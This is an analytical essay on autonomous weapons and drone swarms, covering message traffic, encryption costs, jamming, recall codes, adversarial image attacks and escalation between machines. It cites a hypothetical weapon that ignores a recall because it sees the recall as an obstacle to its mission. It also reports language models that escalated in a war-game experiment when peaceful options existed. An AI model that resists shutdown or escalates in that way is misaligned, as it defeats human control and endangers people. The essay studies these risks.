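Here N is the effective size of the swarm (the number of vehicles, less one if they communicate), V their speed, R the range of their sonar, λ the rate at which they are lost and A the area. A silent swarm needs about three times the effective size of a communicating one to cover 20% of the area, and about ten times to cover 80%. At 80% coverage, it takes roughly 90 silent vehicles to match ten communicating ones. The model slightly overstates the benefit of communication because it assumes that every survivor learns of a loss at once. Even so, the gap is large enough to explain why designers let swarms transmit at all.

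### How traffic grows with numbers

If each of N drones broadcasts one message that all the others can hear, a round of updates takes N transmissions. If each drone messages every other drone separately, it takes N × (N − 1). For ten drones, that is 10 transmissions versus 90, and for 100 drones, 100 versus 9,900.

Designers can avoid most of this growth by limiting which drones communicate with each other. *WONDER* (2026), a method for coordinating drones that provide radio coverage, divides ten drones into groups of three, four and three, which cuts the number of transmissions from 90 to 24. The content of the messages matters even more, because those drones would send about 1,740 times as much data if they exchanged full maps of signal strength instead of short summaries.

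*Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of very small drones, reports that 20 of them building a shared map use about 64 kilobits per second, enough to saturate a standard radio. The delay grows in proportion to the number of drones if one ground station handles all the traffic, but it can stay constant if drones communicate only with their neighbours.

Drones on a shared channel usually take turns or use separate frequencies. *Infra-Swarm* (2026) points out that large swarms run short of time slots and frequencies. With equal slots, the delay grows in proportion to the number of drones, not exponentially as the paper says. If each slot lasts one millisecond, a drone waits 20 milliseconds between turns in a swarm of 20 and 100 milliseconds in a swarm of 100. At 20 metres per second, it flies two metres in 100 milliseconds. The paper proposes that drones watch one another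 with near-infrared cameras instead. This removes the need to broadcast positions, although a camera can't show which target a neighbour has chosen.

As a swarm grows, its message traffic exceeds what a human operator can process before it exceeds what the radios can carry. The Cipher Brief's *Swarming the Battlefield* describes a test in which three US Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones, and quotes Doug Wise, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Wise expects commanders to have hundreds or thousands of platforms sending and needing updates, and doubts that any human could keep up. If 100 drones each send ten messages a second, they produce 1,000 messages a second, so an operator can only supervise a summary prepared by software.

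### The bandwidth that encryption uses

*ChaCha20 and Poly1305 for IETF Protocols* (Nir and Langley, 2018) describes a widely used encryption method that adds 28 bytes to each message. The encrypted text itself is as long as the original, and the added bytes are a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte authentication tag. The nonce is a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key, and the tag lets the receiver detect a forged or altered message.

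Consider 100 drones that each broadcast ten 20-byte messages a second. With eight bits to a byte, their traffic is:

100 × 10 × 20 × 8 = 160,000 bits per second, or 160 kbit/s

The additions lengthen each message from 20 bytes to 48, which raises the total to 384 kbit/s, or 2.4 times as much. The same 28 bytes add only 2.8% to a 1,000-byte video packet, so the complaint about bandwidth is justified for short, frequent messages but hardly applies to video. Even for short messages, 2.4 is near the upper end, because radios add their own headers with or without encryption. With 20 bytes of headers, the factor falls to 1.7.

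Designers can reduce the traffic further. If the nonce is a simple counter, the receiver can work out most of it, and sending only four of its 12 bytes cuts the total to 320 kbit/s. Designers can instead bundle ten messages into one packet each second, which needs only 182 kbit/s. But the oldest position in the packet is then almost a second out of date, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second has moved nearly 20 metres.

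A shorter tag also saves space. Nir and Langley forbid this because it makes forgery easier, but MAVLink, a common protocol for small drones, accepts a shorter one. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, a signed message carries 13 extra bytes, six of which are the signature. The 100 drones would then need 264 kbit/s. A random guess at a six-byte signature succeeds about once in 280 trillion attempts, which is probably safe enough for a position report that expires within a minute. The signature proves only who sent a message, and anyone can still read the content. According to *MAVLink Message Signing*, a manual page for the popular autopilot program PX4, PX4 leaves signing off by default.

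For a weapon, authentication matters more than secrecy, because an enemy who can forge an order may be able to redirect a drone. Reading a position report only tells the enemy where one drone was a moment ago.

### Delay and processing power

Sources disagree about how much overhead encryption adds on a drone. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (2019) warns that authenticated encryption lengthens packets, adds delay and wastes the autopilot's energy. *MAVSec* (2019) compared encrypted and unencrypted MAVLink traffic and found that the number of packets sent differed negligibly and processor use was very similar. Both can be right, because the ChaCha20 cipher tested in *MAVSec* doesn't lengthen packets by itself, while an authentication tag does.

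Bhatt, Penumatsa and Kumar (2025), in *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications*, simulated 100 drones with encryption, digital signatures and a score for each drone's trustworthiness. Security and control messages made up about 10% of the traffic. That is much lower than the 140% increase above, but a 64-byte signature can be a small share of traffic only if most packets are large. Messages took 62 milliseconds to arrive, compared with 50 for a simpler protocol with no trust checks. A drone flying at 20 metres per second moves about 24 centimetres in the extra 12 milliseconds, and that loss of accuracy hardly matters for most purposes.

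Processing can be a tighter limit. On a small 240 MHz chip, Bhatt and colleagues measured 1.6 milliseconds to encrypt 256 bytes and 3.5 milliseconds to check a digital signature. At that speed, a drone receiving ten signed messages a second from each of 99 others would need about 3.5 seconds to check one second's messages. Designers can reserve signatures for rare, important orders and protect routine reports with tags based on a shared key, which take less computation to check. Better ciphers also help, and in 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, published a family of encryption methods for small devices with little memory and power.

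### Keys and captured drones

Encryption works only while the enemy lacks the key. The simplest scheme gives every drone the same group key, so one broadcast serves the whole swarm, but a single captured drone exposes all the swarm's traffic. If each pair of drones in a swarm of 100 has its own key, a capture exposes only the 99 keys on that drone. However, the swarm then needs 4,950 keys, and each broadcast becomes 99 separately encrypted messages, which would raise the traffic in the example from 384 kbit/s to about 38,000 kbit/s.

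In *postmodern warfare*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant favoured a shared encryption key and was not worried about leaks, because an enemy would still need more armed vehicles to win. A critic replied by offering to play chess without a queen if the opponent could not see the critic's pieces. The reply is persuasive because an enemy who can see every position can concentrate a smaller force where it matters, at least until the swarm changes its key.

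Changing a swarm's group key after a drone is captured takes time. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the ground station broadcasts a signed notice that a drone is no longer trustworthy. The other drones then refuse any new connection with it, and the captured drone can't forge a notice because only the station can sign one. But it still holds the group key, so it can read broadcasts until the station sends the others a new key.

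The new key needs little bandwidth. Sending a 32-byte key with 28 bytes of protection separately to 99 drones takes about a third of a second at 160 kbit/s. But every drone has to receive it. If jamming destroys 5% of the messages, about five drones do not get the key and cannot decrypt the others' messages until the station resends it. Schemes in which all members help to compute the key are more demanding. *Authentication and Handover Challenges and Methods for Drone Swarms* (2022) criticises one that repeats the computation whenever a drone joins, because a swarm's membership changes often.

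Loading keys also takes staff time. PX4 accepts a new key only through a cable, which stops an attacker from changing it by radio. At two minutes per drone, a technician would need more than three hours to prepare 100 drones. The key is stored on a memory card in the drone, so someone who captures the drone could get the key. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) points out that public-key systems avoid a single shared secret, but each device must still store its private key securely and someone must send keys safely over the air.

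### The unencrypted video from Iraq

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used a $26 program to watch live video from American Predator drones. The militants received a signal that anyone could receive, so the headline of Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009), which carries the opening of the story, overstates what happened. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* reports that officials had no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone.

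American forces had found copies of the video on a Shiite militant's laptop late in 2008, and on other laptops the following July. Long War Journal (2009) explains that the US government had known about the weakness since the Bosnia campaign of the 1990s but had assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit it. People in Bosnia had already done so, and *UAV video remains free to download* (2012) repeats a story that they found it easier to pick up live American military video than the Disney Channel.

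Encryption adds so little data to video that bandwidth was not the obstacle to encrypting the Predator's feeds. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), suspected that the causes were old hardware, cost and the difficulty of managing keys. Video encryptors were uncommon when engineers designed the Predator in the mid-1990s, and one might have added considerable weight and expense. By the time interception became easy, the military had built many ground stations to the old design. CBS News also reported that encryption would be expensive to add to the Predator's proprietary technology.

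In *Intercepting Predator Video*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier attributed the lack of video encryption mainly to the difficulty of managing keys. He noted that the Predator's control channel had always been encrypted, because it ran to a few airmen at desks on American bases. The video, however, went to soldiers of several nationalities, with different security clearances and equipment, in places that kept changing. Fox Business' *Unencrypted drone video advantageous to U.S. military, despite risks* quotes a software executive as saying that anyone using encrypted video would have needed a clearance, and that many of the soldiers who relied on the video had none.

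Schneier concluded that leaving the video open was "almost certainly the right decision", because a militant who sees a random stretch of video rarely knows where it was filmed, while a soldier whose key fails may lose the picture in the middle of a fight. If key failures would black out the video in 20 of every 1,000 missions, while interception of open video would spoil five, and the two are equally harmful, then encryption does more harm than good. If better key management cut the blackouts to two, encryption would do more good than harm. Bellovin made the same comparison in terms of lives lost and stressed that the answer changes as interception gets easier. A Predator at 1,500 metres is in line of sight of receivers almost 140 km away.

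Readers of Schneier's essay raised two good objections. One was that militants who study the video over a long period learn what American crews see as a target, and can use this to mislead them. The other was that satellite television companies had already solved the problem of managing keys by giving each receiver its own key and cutting off stolen ones. Another reader replied that this works only if the sender knows who the receivers are, which is often not the case in coalition operations.

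The Pentagon promised to encrypt everything by 2014, but by late 2012 it had encrypted only 30% to 50%. Encryption is easier for an autonomous swarm in one respect, because its receivers are machines that need no security clearance. But those machines carry their keys over enemy territory, where they could be captured.

### Why resistance to jamming costs more

Encryption hides the content of a message but does nothing to help it arrive. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and the receiver has to pick out the signal from the noise. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a formula for the highest rate at which a link can carry data without errors:

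C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the power of the signal at the receiver and N is the power of the noise there, including the jammer's. For a band one megahertz wide, the limits are as follows:

| Signal power ÷ noise power | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 4,000 kbit/s |
| 1 | 1,000 kbit/s |
| 0.15 | 202 kbit/s |
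| 0.01 | 14 kbit/s |

Encryption raises the data rate the 100 drones need from 160 to 384 kbit/s, a factor of 2.4. The clear link in the top row carries either rate easily. In the third row, jamming has cut the link's capacity by a factor of 20, so the unprotected messages still fit but the encrypted ones do not. The swarm can keep its encryption if each drone sends four messages a second instead of ten, which needs 154 kbit/s. Real radios fall short of Shannon's limit, so an actual swarm would have to reduce its message rate under weaker jamming than this.

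Designers who expect jamming often have radios send data slowly over a wide band. The receiver then gathers more signal energy for each bit, and the jammer has to spread its power across the whole band. Over the same band, a 10 kbit/s message can withstand roughly ten times as much jamming power as a 100 kbit/s one. Resisting jamming therefore usually reduces the data rate more than keeping messages secret does. But jamming resistance also depends on secrecy, because a radio that hops between frequencies follows a pattern computed from a secret key, and an enemy who obtains the key can follow the hops.

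A stronger transmitter also helps against jamming, but it is easier to find. Electronic sensors can locate a radio without decrypting its signals, according to a Hoover Institution note on drone swarms. In open air, quadrupling the power doubles the distance at which an enemy can detect the signal. Low power, short bursts and narrow beams make detection harder.

The Hoover note describes laser links as promising, since they are narrow, hard to intercept and able to carry much more data than radio. Air forces have fitted them to some drones to communicate with the ground, but links between drones in flight are at an early stage. The critic in *postmodern warfare* objected that fog, dust or a smoke bomb can block a laser, and that two manoeuvring drones struggle to keep a beam on each other. The Hoover note also recommends quantum key distribution, which reveals whether anyone has intercepted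 a key on its way to a drone, but doesn't protect the key if the enemy captures the drone carrying it.

### Coordination when messages fail

The opening post of *postmodern warfare* claimed that computer command systems coordinate perfectly and instantly. A critic replied that they can do neither on a battlefield. Signals travel no faster than light, and computer scientists have long studied how hard it is for a group to agree on one plan when some members may send false or conflicting messages (the Byzantine generals problem). The speed of light is a minor limit within a swarm, since a signal covers 10 km in 33 millionths of a second. Disagreement is a more serious problem, because if only half the drones receive an update, the swarm may split into two groups that follow different plans.

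The critic gave an example from strategy games that applies equally to drones. Two groups each watch one of two roads to their base. The enemy is stronger than either group but weaker than both together, and it may come down either road or stay at its own base. If the groups can communicate, they always meet the enemy together and win. If the link fails, the group that sees an empty road cannot tell whether the enemy is on the other road or at home, so it has to guess where to go, and it is wrong half the time. Restoring the link later lets the groups merge their maps, but it doesn't reverse a defeat.

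The defender of swarms accepted most of these objections but thought them manageable. Drones can limit their messages to what has changed since the last update, and a drone that loses contact can carry on with its last orders, alone or in a smaller group. The objections do seem manageable for tasks that divide easily, such as searching separate areas, but not for attacks in which all the drones must arrive together. The opening post also gives a historical reason for letting small units act alone. When better radios arrived in the 1960s, commanders used them to direct their troops more closely, sometimes from helicopters. The post argues that such central control makes a force rigid and prone to sudden collapse.

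### Cables and onboard guidance in Ukraine

Jamming in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards weapons that depend less on radio. According to the Hoover note, much of the war has taken place without usable satellite navigation, and many drones there operate largely on their own.

One solution is a fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it as it flies. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Radio jamming doesn't affect it, and it emits no radio signal for the enemy to locate. But the fibre limits the drone's range, often to 10–20 km, takes up weight that could have gone to batteries or explosives, and can snag or break. It also works better for one pilot flying one drone than for a large swarm.

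The other solution is onboard guidance for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot flies by radio and marks a target on the screen, then a program tracks the target and steers the drone into it. The radio link is usually worst in the last stretch, because the drone drops low, hills and buildings block the signal, and jammers are often near the things they protect. If a drone has a 10% chance of losing its link in each of the last ten seconds, it keeps the link to the end only 35% of the time. A drone that guides itself for those ten seconds doesn't need the link.

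Published estimates suggest that autonomous navigation greatly improves hit rates. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. In the same year Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, put the success rate at 10% to 20% for manually flown drones and 70% to 80% for those with autonomous navigation. At 15%, a unit needs 15 drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit, while at 75% it needs two. These are field estimates, not results of a controlled trial, and some of the gap may reflect better crews or easier targets. Even if the true improvement were half as large, Ukraine would have a strong reason to adopt the technology.

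### Recalling a weapon without a link

Weapons that resist jamming differ in how long a person can still call off the attack:

| Method of control | Effect of radio jamming | Time in which a person can call it off |
|---|---|---|
| Radio throughout | Pilot loses control | Until the link fails |
| Cable throughout | None | Until impact, unless the cable breaks |
| Radio, then onboard guidance | Small once the pilot has marked a target | Until the link fails, often seconds before impact |
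| Autonomous search with no link | None | None after launch |

Only the last of these is an autonomous weapon. A weapon guided by cable can resist jamming and remain under human control, but the cable limits its range. Onboard guidance reduces human control, but only for a short time. If civilians enter the target area once every ten hours on average, the chance that they arrive during a 20-second final approach is about 0.06%. For a weapon that searches the area for two hours without a link, the chance is 18%.

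A political decision to stop can also come too late to prevent further attacks. *postmodern warfare* calls the choice of when to stop one of the most important in war, and warns that designers may leave it out. If a government agrees to a ceasefire while its weapons are searching for targets with no receiver and two hours of fuel left, they may keep attacking for two hours.

A receiver that never transmits would reduce this danger without revealing the weapon's position. A recall order also needs very little data. An encrypted 48-byte order takes about 27 milliseconds to send at 14 kbit/s, the theoretical limit when the noise is 100 times as strong as the signal. A designer can therefore make a recall order withstand much heavier jamming than live video or a swarm's constant updates can. An enemy may also try to forge the order.

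Enough jamming will still block the order, so the designer has to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact. The 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets in that situation. The choice is harder for an autonomous weapon, because a jammer can prevent its recall if it carries on without contact, or end its mission if it needs continuing permission to operate.

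## Safety features that an enemy can exploit

A safety feature reduces accidents by making a weapon hold fire, stop or turn back under certain conditions. An enemy who learns those conditions can try to create or fake them. If a drone lands whenever it loses contact, the enemy has a reason to jam it, and if it spares ambulances, the enemy has a reason to paint red crosses on army trucks.

### Predictability

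The Future of Life Institute's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), a post on the EA Forum by a group that campaigns for limits on these weapons, argues that this conflict becomes severe when autonomous weapons fight each other. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Commanders need to know in advance what their weapon will attack and when.
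2. An enemy can exploit whatever is predictable about it.
3. Competition therefore favours weapons that improvise over weapons that follow clear rules, and it also favours faster reactions.
4. Weapons on both sides end up reacting to each other in ways that nobody foresaw, too fast for people to step in.

Interviewed in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks points out that nobody in a chain of command would want a truly unpredictable weapon, because the officer who deploys it answers for its failures. This also slows the competition in step 3. But Danks thinks some unpredictability comes with autonomy. An officer who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces doesn't know what route it will take, which is usually harmless, or exactly whom it will treat as hostile, which could be disastrous.

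Software security provides good evidence that attackers exploit predictable behaviour. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that automated defences built from one family of AI models behave alike, so a single flaw can expose every copy. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, see the same danger in weapons that use publicly available models, because an enemy can download and study them. They recommend using several different models for the same task and rebuilding them regularly. If 1,000 drones share one program, a flaw in it affects them all. If the drones are split evenly among five programs, the flaw affects only 200, as long as the other programs don't share it, but the owner then has five programs to test.

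An enemy can exploit a rule only after learning it, however, so a weapon's owner can gain an advantage by keeping the rules secret. This advantage shrinks over time, since each engagement reveals something about the rules and a captured weapon may reveal a great deal. Some rules can't be secret. For example, if a navy wants foreign patrol boats to keep clear of its automatic guns, it has to tell them how close they may come.

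A weapon can also vary its tactics without varying what it may attack. Suppose a drone can approach a radar station from the north or the south, and the defenders can guard only one side. It succeeds 80% of the time on the unguarded side and 20% on the guarded one. If it always comes from the north, the defenders will learn to guard that side, and it will succeed only 20% of the time. If it chooses between the two sides at random, it succeeds 50% of the time whatever the defenders do. Its owner can't predict which side a particular drone will choose, but can still limit every drone to radars within a marked area.

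The revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026, as NDTV reported, says the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. But fast weapons don't have to improvise. Feldman and colleagues compare combat between machines to unarmed fighting, in which a trained fighter relies on practised reflexes because there is no time to think of anything new. They also describe how ships with the Aegis air defence system have their rules approved in advance. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission and writes several packages of rules. The captain activates whichever one fits, so the ship can change its behaviour quickly without improvising.

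The Institute's argument is therefore too strong as a general claim about tactics. It is more convincing when the enemy exploits a limit on the attack, because the obvious way to make the weapon more effective is to loosen that limit.

### The off switch

A recall command lets people stop a weapon they launched by mistake, but the enemy may forge or jam it. Danks says of an off button that "the adversary is going to try very hard to push the button themselves." A forged command ends a mission the owner wanted to continue. If the enemy jams a real command, the owner can't stop the weapon from hitting people by mistake.

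The longest experience of this dilemma comes from nuclear missiles. They are not autonomous weapons, since people choose their targets, but recalling them poses the same difficulty. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) explains that the United States cannot recall or disable its nuclear missiles after launch, and that this was deliberate. Missiles on test flights usually carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by radio. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear force, refused to put the explosives on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets would find a way to set them all off in flight.

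That fear has some basis, because states do look for ways to disable each other's weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* describes it as highly unlikely that the United States would hack a rival's nuclear command system to prepare a first strike, but adds that China and Russia will find the possibility hard to dismiss.

*Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) proposed a design to answer the Air Command's objection. Each missile would hold a secret random number of 32 binary digits and destroy itself only if it received the same number. There are about 4.3 billion possible numbers, so if the missile accepts no more than 100 attempts during its flight, an enemy who guesses has about one chance in 43 million of destroying it. Listening to old messages doesn't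 help the enemy either, because earlier random numbers can't be used to predict later ones.

Theft is a more serious danger than guessing. Frankel suggested keeping the codes at several sites and splitting each one, so that a spy at a single site could not get a whole code. The benefit is easiest to see with cheaper weapons. Suppose an air force launches 1,000 drones, and a recall command would prevent four wrong strikes. If all the drones share one code and the enemy has a 1% chance of stealing it, theft would stop ten missions on average. The main objection, however, is that the enemy could stop all 1,000 drones at once, at a moment it chooses. With ten codes for 100 drones each, and a separate 1% chance of losing each code, the average loss is still ten missions, but losing the whole force becomes almost impossible.

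Frankel also proposed a second code that disables the off switch. In peace and in a crisis, the missile would obey a command to destroy itself. Once leaders had irreversibly decided on war, they would send the second code, and no radio signal could restore the switch. A stolen destruct code would then be useless, but the leaders could no longer destroy the missiles in flight if they changed their minds, for instance because the other side offered a ceasefire. Frankel would keep the second code with senior commanders, so that a control centre could still stop a missile fired through a misunderstanding lower down. War on the Rocks describes a similar problem with launch controls. After a first limited nuclear strike, the American system stays ready for further strikes instead of resetting its codes, which makes an unauthorised launch more likely just when leaders most need to control escalation.

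Allen and Levin argue that better encryption has made a secure one-way link to a missile feasible. They are probably right about the radio link, but spies are also a risk. The former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was no risk, and no engineer can promise that about spies. An off switch might also tempt leaders to launch early, thinking they could cancel later. Frankel acknowledged that a president might "play chicken" in this way, though he thought the history of the Cold War made it unlikely.

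An off switch can also fail without enemy involvement. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* notes that a software switch works only if the weapon still responds to commands. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that is ordered to defend a position at all costs and ignores a recall because it treats the recall as an obstacle to its mission. A designer can guard against this by putting the switch in a separate circuit that cuts power to the warhead, whatever the targeting program computes.

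Danks would rely instead on a decision before launch, after which it may be impossible to recall the weapon. This leaves the enemy no safety feature to trigger. The approach suits a missile that flies for two minutes better than a loitering munition that searches for hours, because much more can change during a long search.

### When contact fails

A weapon also needs a rule for what to do if it hears nothing. Suppose a drone succeeds in 80% of the missions it completes. It makes a wrong strike in 2% of them if nobody supervises it, and in 1% if an operator can watch and intervene. The results over 100 missions depend on how often the enemy jams the link:

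| Missions jammed | Drone stops without contact | Drone carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 successes, 0.6 wrong strikes | 80 successes, 1.4 wrong strikes |
| 100 | No successes, no wrong strikes | 80 successes, 2 wrong strikes |

If the enemy jams 40 missions, drones that carry on achieve 32 more successes and make 0.8 more wrong strikes than drones that stop. But an enemy who notices that jamming stops the drone will jam as many missions as possible, which moves the results towards the bottom row. Jamming a drone that carries on doesn't protect the target and makes a wrong strike more likely, often on the enemy's own territory, so the enemy has less reason to jam it.

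A drone that stops puts its own side at risk, because soldiers who were counting on the attack don't get it, and the enemy may capture the drone if it lands intact. If the drone carries on instead, the risk shifts to the people near its target. Most of them are likely to be civilians who had no say in the decision, but they may include friendly troops who have advanced into the area since launch. A commander who chooses a drone that carries on is therefore accepting a risk that falls largely on other people.

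Designers can also choose a rule between these two. A drone that loses contact could stop looking for new targets, as the Pentagon required of semi-autonomous weapons in 2012, but finish attacking a target that a person has already approved. The enemy then gains nothing by jamming the drone's final approach, although it can still cut the search short. The rule could also depend on the political situation, as in Frankel's design. During a crisis, a single wrong strike might start a war, so stopping is worth more failed missions than it would be once a war has begun.

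### Ambulances and other protected objects

The law of war protects ambulances and forbids armed forces to disguise military vehicles as ambulances. A weapon can follow a simple version of this law by never attacking a vehicle that displays a red cross. Feldman and colleagues warn that adversaries will know a weapon must obey the law and will try to exploit this.

Suppose 100 vehicles marked with red crosses pass through an area in a month, and five of them secretly carry ammunition. A weapon that spares all marked vehicles would let those five through, while one that attacks them all would also destroy 95 real ambulances. If the enemy learns that the disguise works and sends 45 more false ambulances, 50 of the 145 marked vehicles would be military. Attacking them all would still destroy almost two real ambulances for each false one.

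Abandoning the rule would therefore be a poor response even to widespread abuse, and would punish the wounded for what the enemy's commanders did. A real ambulance can lose its protection if its crew uses it to harm the other side, but normally only after a warning. Recognising a symbol is not enough to judge whether this has happened. A weapon can instead hold fire and alert a person, who can check where the vehicle came from and perhaps have troops stop it at a checkpoint. The disguise then protects the enemy only temporarily, provided there are enough people to do the checking.

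### Deceptive images and the price of robustness

An enemy can make a weapon misread a scene without tampering with its software. Danks calls this "passive hacking" and gives the example of tape on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car mistake it for a speed limit sign. Kallenborn warns in *Swords and Shields* that in an extreme case such deception could make weapons fire on friendly forces. Using several kinds of sensor makes simple tricks harder. Kallenborn thinks deception may favour defenders on the whole, because they control the ground and can prepare it.

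One well-studied form of deception is the adversarial example, an image with small changes, often too slight for a person to notice, that cause a program to misclassify it. The main defence is adversarial training, in which designers generate such images during training and teach the program to classify them correctly. A program that resists them is called robust. A weapon designer needs to know whether robustness makes the program less accurate on ordinary images, because lower accuracy would mean more misidentified targets when no enemy is interfering.

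*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that making a classifier harder to fool can make it less accurate. The proof concerns an abstract problem, but the same idea applies to identifying tanks and trucks. Suppose a vehicle's outline identifies it correctly 95% of the time, while hundreds of faint clues, such as slight differences in texture, are each nearly useless but together are right more than 99% of the time. The enemy can't change the outline, but can shift all the faint clues a little so that together they indicate the wrong vehicle.

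In some images, the outline suggests a tank and the faint clues suggest a truck. Such an image is almost certainly one of the 5% of trucks with a misleading outline if there has been no interference, but probably one of the 95% of tanks with a correct outline if there has. The program has to give the same answer either way, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases. Because 95 is 19 times five, each percentage point of accuracy that the designer gives up on ordinary images adds at most 19 points of accuracy under interference. A program that is right 99% of the time on ordinary images can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under interference, while one that relies on the outline alone is right 95% of the time in both conditions.

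*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) replied that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" to real image classification, because near-identical images from different classes are rare in the standard collections. This is less reassuring in war, where an army may disguise a missile launcher to look like a lorry. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes another explanation: accuracy falls because the models are too simple to be both accurate and robust. If so, larger models should lose less accuracy.

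In practice, most robust models have been less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average drop in accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four tests, and was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The gap has narrowed but has not closed.

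Some newer methods lose much less accuracy. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model on adversarial images from the start instead of adding them at the end. It classified 74.8% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, against 76.6% for a well-known standard model, and 60% under attack, where the standard model scored zero. But their model was also larger and had different training data, and adversarial training often takes five to ten times more computing. On especially difficult photographs, their model scored 46.1%, against 77.5% for the standard model. A weapon working in smoke or bad light might meet many difficult images, so the small loss on ordinary ones could understate how much accuracy it would lose in use.

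Place recognition, which a drone can use to navigate when satellite signals fail, has made similar progress. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) raised two models' scores under attack from zero to 47.3% and 55.3%, while their scores on ordinary images fell by less than five points. Plain adversarial training scored higher under attack but lost 13 or 14 points on ordinary images. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a method that greatly reduces this loss in models that combine images and text.

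Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often the enemy attacks the program in this way. With Wang and colleagues' ImageNet figures, the robust model makes fewer errors overall if at least 3% of images are adversarial. With Bunzel's ImageNet averages, the threshold is about 15% if the standard model always fails under attack. Both calculations treat all errors as equally serious, although mistaking a bus for a tank is far worse than the reverse.

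These tests also assume an attacker who can alter the digital image directly. An enemy on a battlefield usually has to alter the scene instead, which is harder. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested printed patterns on vehicles and detected no effect in the physical trial, but the trial was too small to rule out the modest success rate of about 12% predicted in simulation. Most earlier studies also found physical deception harder than digital deception, although at least one reported that physical deception worked. Laboratory figures for accuracy under attack may therefore exaggerate the danger from this kind of deception, but they do not measure the danger from cheaper methods such as nets, smoke and inflatable decoys.

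### The flash crash and escalation between machines

The last step of the Future of Life Institute's argument is that fast weapons will interact in unforeseen ways. The standard analogy is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. An automated trade interacted with high-speed trading programs, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes, according to Defense One. A "flash war" would be a similar spiral between weapons.

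An incident can escalate even if both sides' programs work as designed. If each side answers an attack with 20% more force than it received, the force grows about sixfold after ten responses. If each answers with 20% less, it falls to about a tenth. A small difference in the rules therefore decides whether an incident grows or dies out, and neither side can test how the two programs will interact without the other's software.

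The analogy is weakest on how such a spiral ends. An exchange or regulator can halt all the traders together, and after the crash American regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that stop trading when prices plunge. No one has that authority over two hostile armed forces. Each can halt only its own weapons, and doing so alone may leave it exposed. The damage also differs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a market crash affects only money. But the analogy exaggerates the danger in one respect, because trading programs can keep trading while the market is open, whereas weapons take time to reach their targets and eventually run out of ammunition.

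Defense One suggests "human circuit breakers", which amount to keeping a human on the loop. A designer could also make a weapon pause after a fixed number of shots until a person lets it continue. But if an enemy learns that an air defence system pauses after ten shots, it can send eleven drones. The Institute fears that armed forces will see any such ability to hold back as a weakness. A secret or varying limit would be harder to exploit but would reassure an opponent less.

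There is little direct evidence about escalation between machines. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models played the governments of eight countries. All five models showed some escalation, even when peaceful options were available. But these were general-purpose models from 2024 or earlier, and they were making political decisions rather than controlling weapons. The result is a reason for caution about AI advice in a crisis, but it is weak evidence of how two air defence systems would interact.

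The Institute also argues that even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh the soldiers' lives that autonomous weapons might save. It puts the chance of such a war over the next few decades at between 0.5% and 20%, and the deaths in the first year at one to seven billion. Raising that chance by a tenth would cause between 500,000 and about 150 million more deaths on average. A critic replying below the post estimated that automation could save 650,000 lives over three decades if it cut deaths in wars involving states by a quarter. The critic thought an increase of a tenth too pessimistic, and expected incidents that destroy machines to escalate less readily than incidents that kill people. With an increase of a tenth, the lives saved would exceed the lives lost only near the bottom of the Institute's range. With a 5% chance of a war that kills two billion people, the same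 increase would cause ten million more deaths on average. Neither side has good evidence of how much autonomous weapons would change the chance of nuclear war, which matters most to the comparison.

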